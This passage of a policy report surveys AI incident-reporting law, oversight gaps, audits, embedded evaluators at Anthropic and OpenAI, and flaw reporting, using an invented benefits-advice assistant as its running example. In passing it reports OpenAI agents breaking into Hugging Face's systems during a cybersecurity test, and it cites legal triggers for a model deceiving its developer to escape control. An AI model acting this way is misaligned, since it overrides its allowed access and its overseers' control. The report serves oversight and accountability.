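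Articles 72 and 73 cover the period after release. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out their current text. Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers may supply some of the data. Under Article 73, the provider must report any *serious incident*, which means that the system directly or indirectly led to one of the following:

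- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

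Suppose the invented agency is in an EU country and also buys a system that decides claims. On 1 March it discovers that the system has been rejecting people from one ethnic group in breach of EU law. The Act requires the agency to tell the provider and the national authority immediately. The provider must send its own report by 16 March at the latest, and the authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days. The provider must also investigate and correct the fault. If the investigation involves altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause, the provider must tell the authorities first, so an engineer who tries a few fixes without telling them could break the law.

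The authority that receives the report depends on who made the system. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into very large online platforms or search engines, with exceptions that include some financial and police systems. The agency's supplier built on another company's model, so it would report to a national authority. If missing information about the model kept that authority from finishing an investigation, it could ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. That could help with the gap between what deployers and developers can each see.

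Almost none of this is in full operation yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It set fixed delays for the high-risk duties, replacing the Commission's plan to tie them to the readiness of the supporting standards (A&O Shearman, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, so in practice they presumably wait for the same dates. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first group has to comply. Its guidance on incident reports was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission opened a consultation on a draft only on 26 September that year (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025).

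Even then, these duties probably would not apply to the benefits-advice assistant. It explains the rules but does not decide claims, so it is unlikely to count as high-risk. If it did, giving up a flat after correct but unhelpful advice would not fit any of the four kinds of serious incident very well. Article 72 is broader because it covers performance as well as incidents. But the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The assistant achieved its purpose of answering the man's question accurately, so a regulator who relied on that definition would repeat the agency's original mistake.

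### Duties for the most advanced models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, adds deadlines for these reports. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them.

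California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. All covered developers must report *critical safety incidents*. These include death or injury caused by loss of control or theft of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property in a single incident. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

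| Rule | Who reports | Main triggers | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The four kinds of serious incident | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Similar harms caused by a model, and serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |
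| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Both state laws cover only severe harm or behaviour that could lead to it. A model could give thousands of people poor advice about their rent, marriages or debts every day without its developer having to report anything. The European rules also cover some less severe harm, since breaches of fundamental rights can be ordinary events. The bias in the hospital software might have counted as such a breach if it had broken an EU law against discrimination.

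Regulators have good reasons to start with catastrophes, which are rarer than ordinary failures, easier to define and harder to reverse. A state office that received a report of every unhelpful conversation would have too many to review. But a narrow law can still cover ordinary conversations. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will learn how often the procedure worked as designed, but the count won't include people whose distress the chatbot failed to detect.

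### What regulators can see between reports

Under all of these duties, a regulator learns of a problem only after the company has noticed it and decided that it counts. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this arrangement is especially unsuitable for AI agents. The AI Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. An agent adapts as it works and uses tools made by others, so a file that described it accurately at release may soon be out of date. In their view, such intermittent oversight leaves regulators without the means to watch agents properly or to step in when necessary.

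The Omnibus partly answers this criticism. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to give it access to the system, explain it and preserve data. It can act on a complaint and doesn't have to open a formal investigation first. To enforce its orders, it can charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. So the office can inspect a system already in use if someone alerts it to a problem. It still needs staff who understand what they find, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments are paying for enough of them. When a national authority asks the office to look into a system the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

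Few claimants would want a regulator reading about their debts through a permanent live feed. The regulator could instead receive weekly counts of each kind of failure, with the right to draw its own random sample of conversations when a count looked odd. Counts also take much less work to check than transcripts.

Regulators could learn more by joining data they already have. Stein and colleagues propose connecting data on AI use and harm, drawing on information sharing in other industries. For example, they suggest combining monitoring of a model's written reasoning with long-term data on how AI spreads through a sector and the harm it does there.

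Suppose eight of 20 benefit agencies use assistants built on the same model, which the developer updates in May. By autumn, the share of closed housing claims that people reopen within three months has risen from 4 to 7 percent at those eight agencies and from 4 to 4.5 percent at the other twelve. The rise is 2.5 points larger at the eight agencies, which suggests that the update did some harm, provided nothing else changed there. A single agency might have blamed its increase on the local economy, and the developer has no claims records. A government could make the comparison if it knew which agencies use which model, when the model changed, and what happened to the claims.

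Developers often don't publish basic facts about their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Staufer and colleagues in 2026, documents 30 widely used agents from public information. Twenty-five of the entries contained no internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Of the 13 agents that could act most independently, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Some of the others may have had thorough tests that weren't published, and the index doesn't measure how any of them behave. But a customer would have very little public safety information for choosing between agents.

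### Audits

An *audit* is an examination by someone outside the organisation against a stated standard. It gives the public a verdict without requiring the company to publish everything, but requiring one by law doesn't guarantee much. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly independent bias audit of certain hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) looked at 391 employers and found audits from 18. The law let employers decide whether their software was covered, so nobody could tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

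An auditor also needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI developers is premature, because companies seldom make structured safety claims that someone could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make such claims and evaluators test them. This would address the first problem, but testing a claim remains difficult where the science is as young as Cotra says.

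She is writing about loss of control. For poor judgment in ordinary use, the agency could make claims much easier to test, such as "when someone asks how to end a claim, the assistant mentions the six-week wait at least 95 percent of the time". An auditor could draw 300 of those conversations at random. If 270 replies mentioned the wait, the rate would be 90 percent, with a margin of error of about three and a half points, and the claim would fail. The auditor has to draw the sample, because an agency that chose the 300 conversations could pass with a much worse assistant.

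### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The pledges followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot test.

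Anthropic moved first. It named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms, which vary widely.

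| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, model architecture and privileged legal material | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter, on chemical and biological weapons, of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
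| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with scoped rules of access | Can publish reports and explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bar results on internal-only models |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

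The limits at OpenAI are substantial. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it looks bad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce likewise says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep the promise.

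On 5 November, METR published two reports on Anthropic that give some idea of what close access can achieve. The work began before the September pledge and was separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Few outsiders could have challenged the company on that point without its internal data.

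Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a fair reason to keep details from competitors, but it doesn't explain why METR should be the only outsider to see them. Under Transluce's agreement, the unredacted report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that is independent of management, which is a partial remedy. A regulator could receive such reports in the same way.

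Money is another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business. Transluce accepts only computing and workspace from OpenAI, but nonprofits that work this way must find money elsewhere. The companies also still choose which evaluators get access.

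Evaluators also rely on employees to speak frankly. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from interviewing them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

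Unlike a voluntary arrangement, which a company can decline to renew, a court order can force the company to hand over documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The case could reveal evidence which no evaluator has the right to publish, but lawsuits take years and begin after the damage has happened.

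Despite their access, these evaluators mostly look for models that deceive their developers, resist control or help someone make a weapon. METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, which presumably includes customers' conversations. This protects privacy, but it means that even the most trusted outsider can't check whether the assistant gives its users sensible advice.

### Flaw reports and incident databases

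Some outside checks need no access to a company. A welfare charity could type 100 versions of the man's message into the benefits assistant, each from an invented person with a different job and family, and count how many replies mentioned the pay cut. If 70 did not, the charity could publish the figure and the agency could repeat the test.

People who find such a fault often don't know whom to tell, and a company's terms of use may forbid the test that revealed it. Software companies have paid outsiders for reports of security holes for decades, but when OpenAI opened its scheme in 2023, it excluded complaints about the content of a model's replies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending the practice to general-purpose AI. It calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise not to punish researchers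 who follow the rules, and a shared centre to pass reports on. The centre matters because one flaw can affect several products. If the fault in the benefits assistant came from the underlying model, other agencies using that model would need to know about it.

The charity would fill in a simple form with the date and version, the messages it typed, how many replies failed, and who could be harmed. Companies may worry about getting too many poor reports, but asking for steps that someone else can repeat would remove many of them.

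Public databases record harm that has already happened. Volunteers and editors run the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news articles. Both help developers learn how similar products have failed, but they are poor guides to how often systems fail because they depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. A car crash or a chatbot that insults a customer is newsworthy, and one event may produce hundreds of articles. A rise in entries could mean that harm has increased or that more reporters are covering AI.

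The man's story wouldn't appear in either database, because neither he nor any journalist knows about it. But if the charity's test became news, people who had closed a claim on the assistant's advice might recognise their own case and ask the agency to review it.
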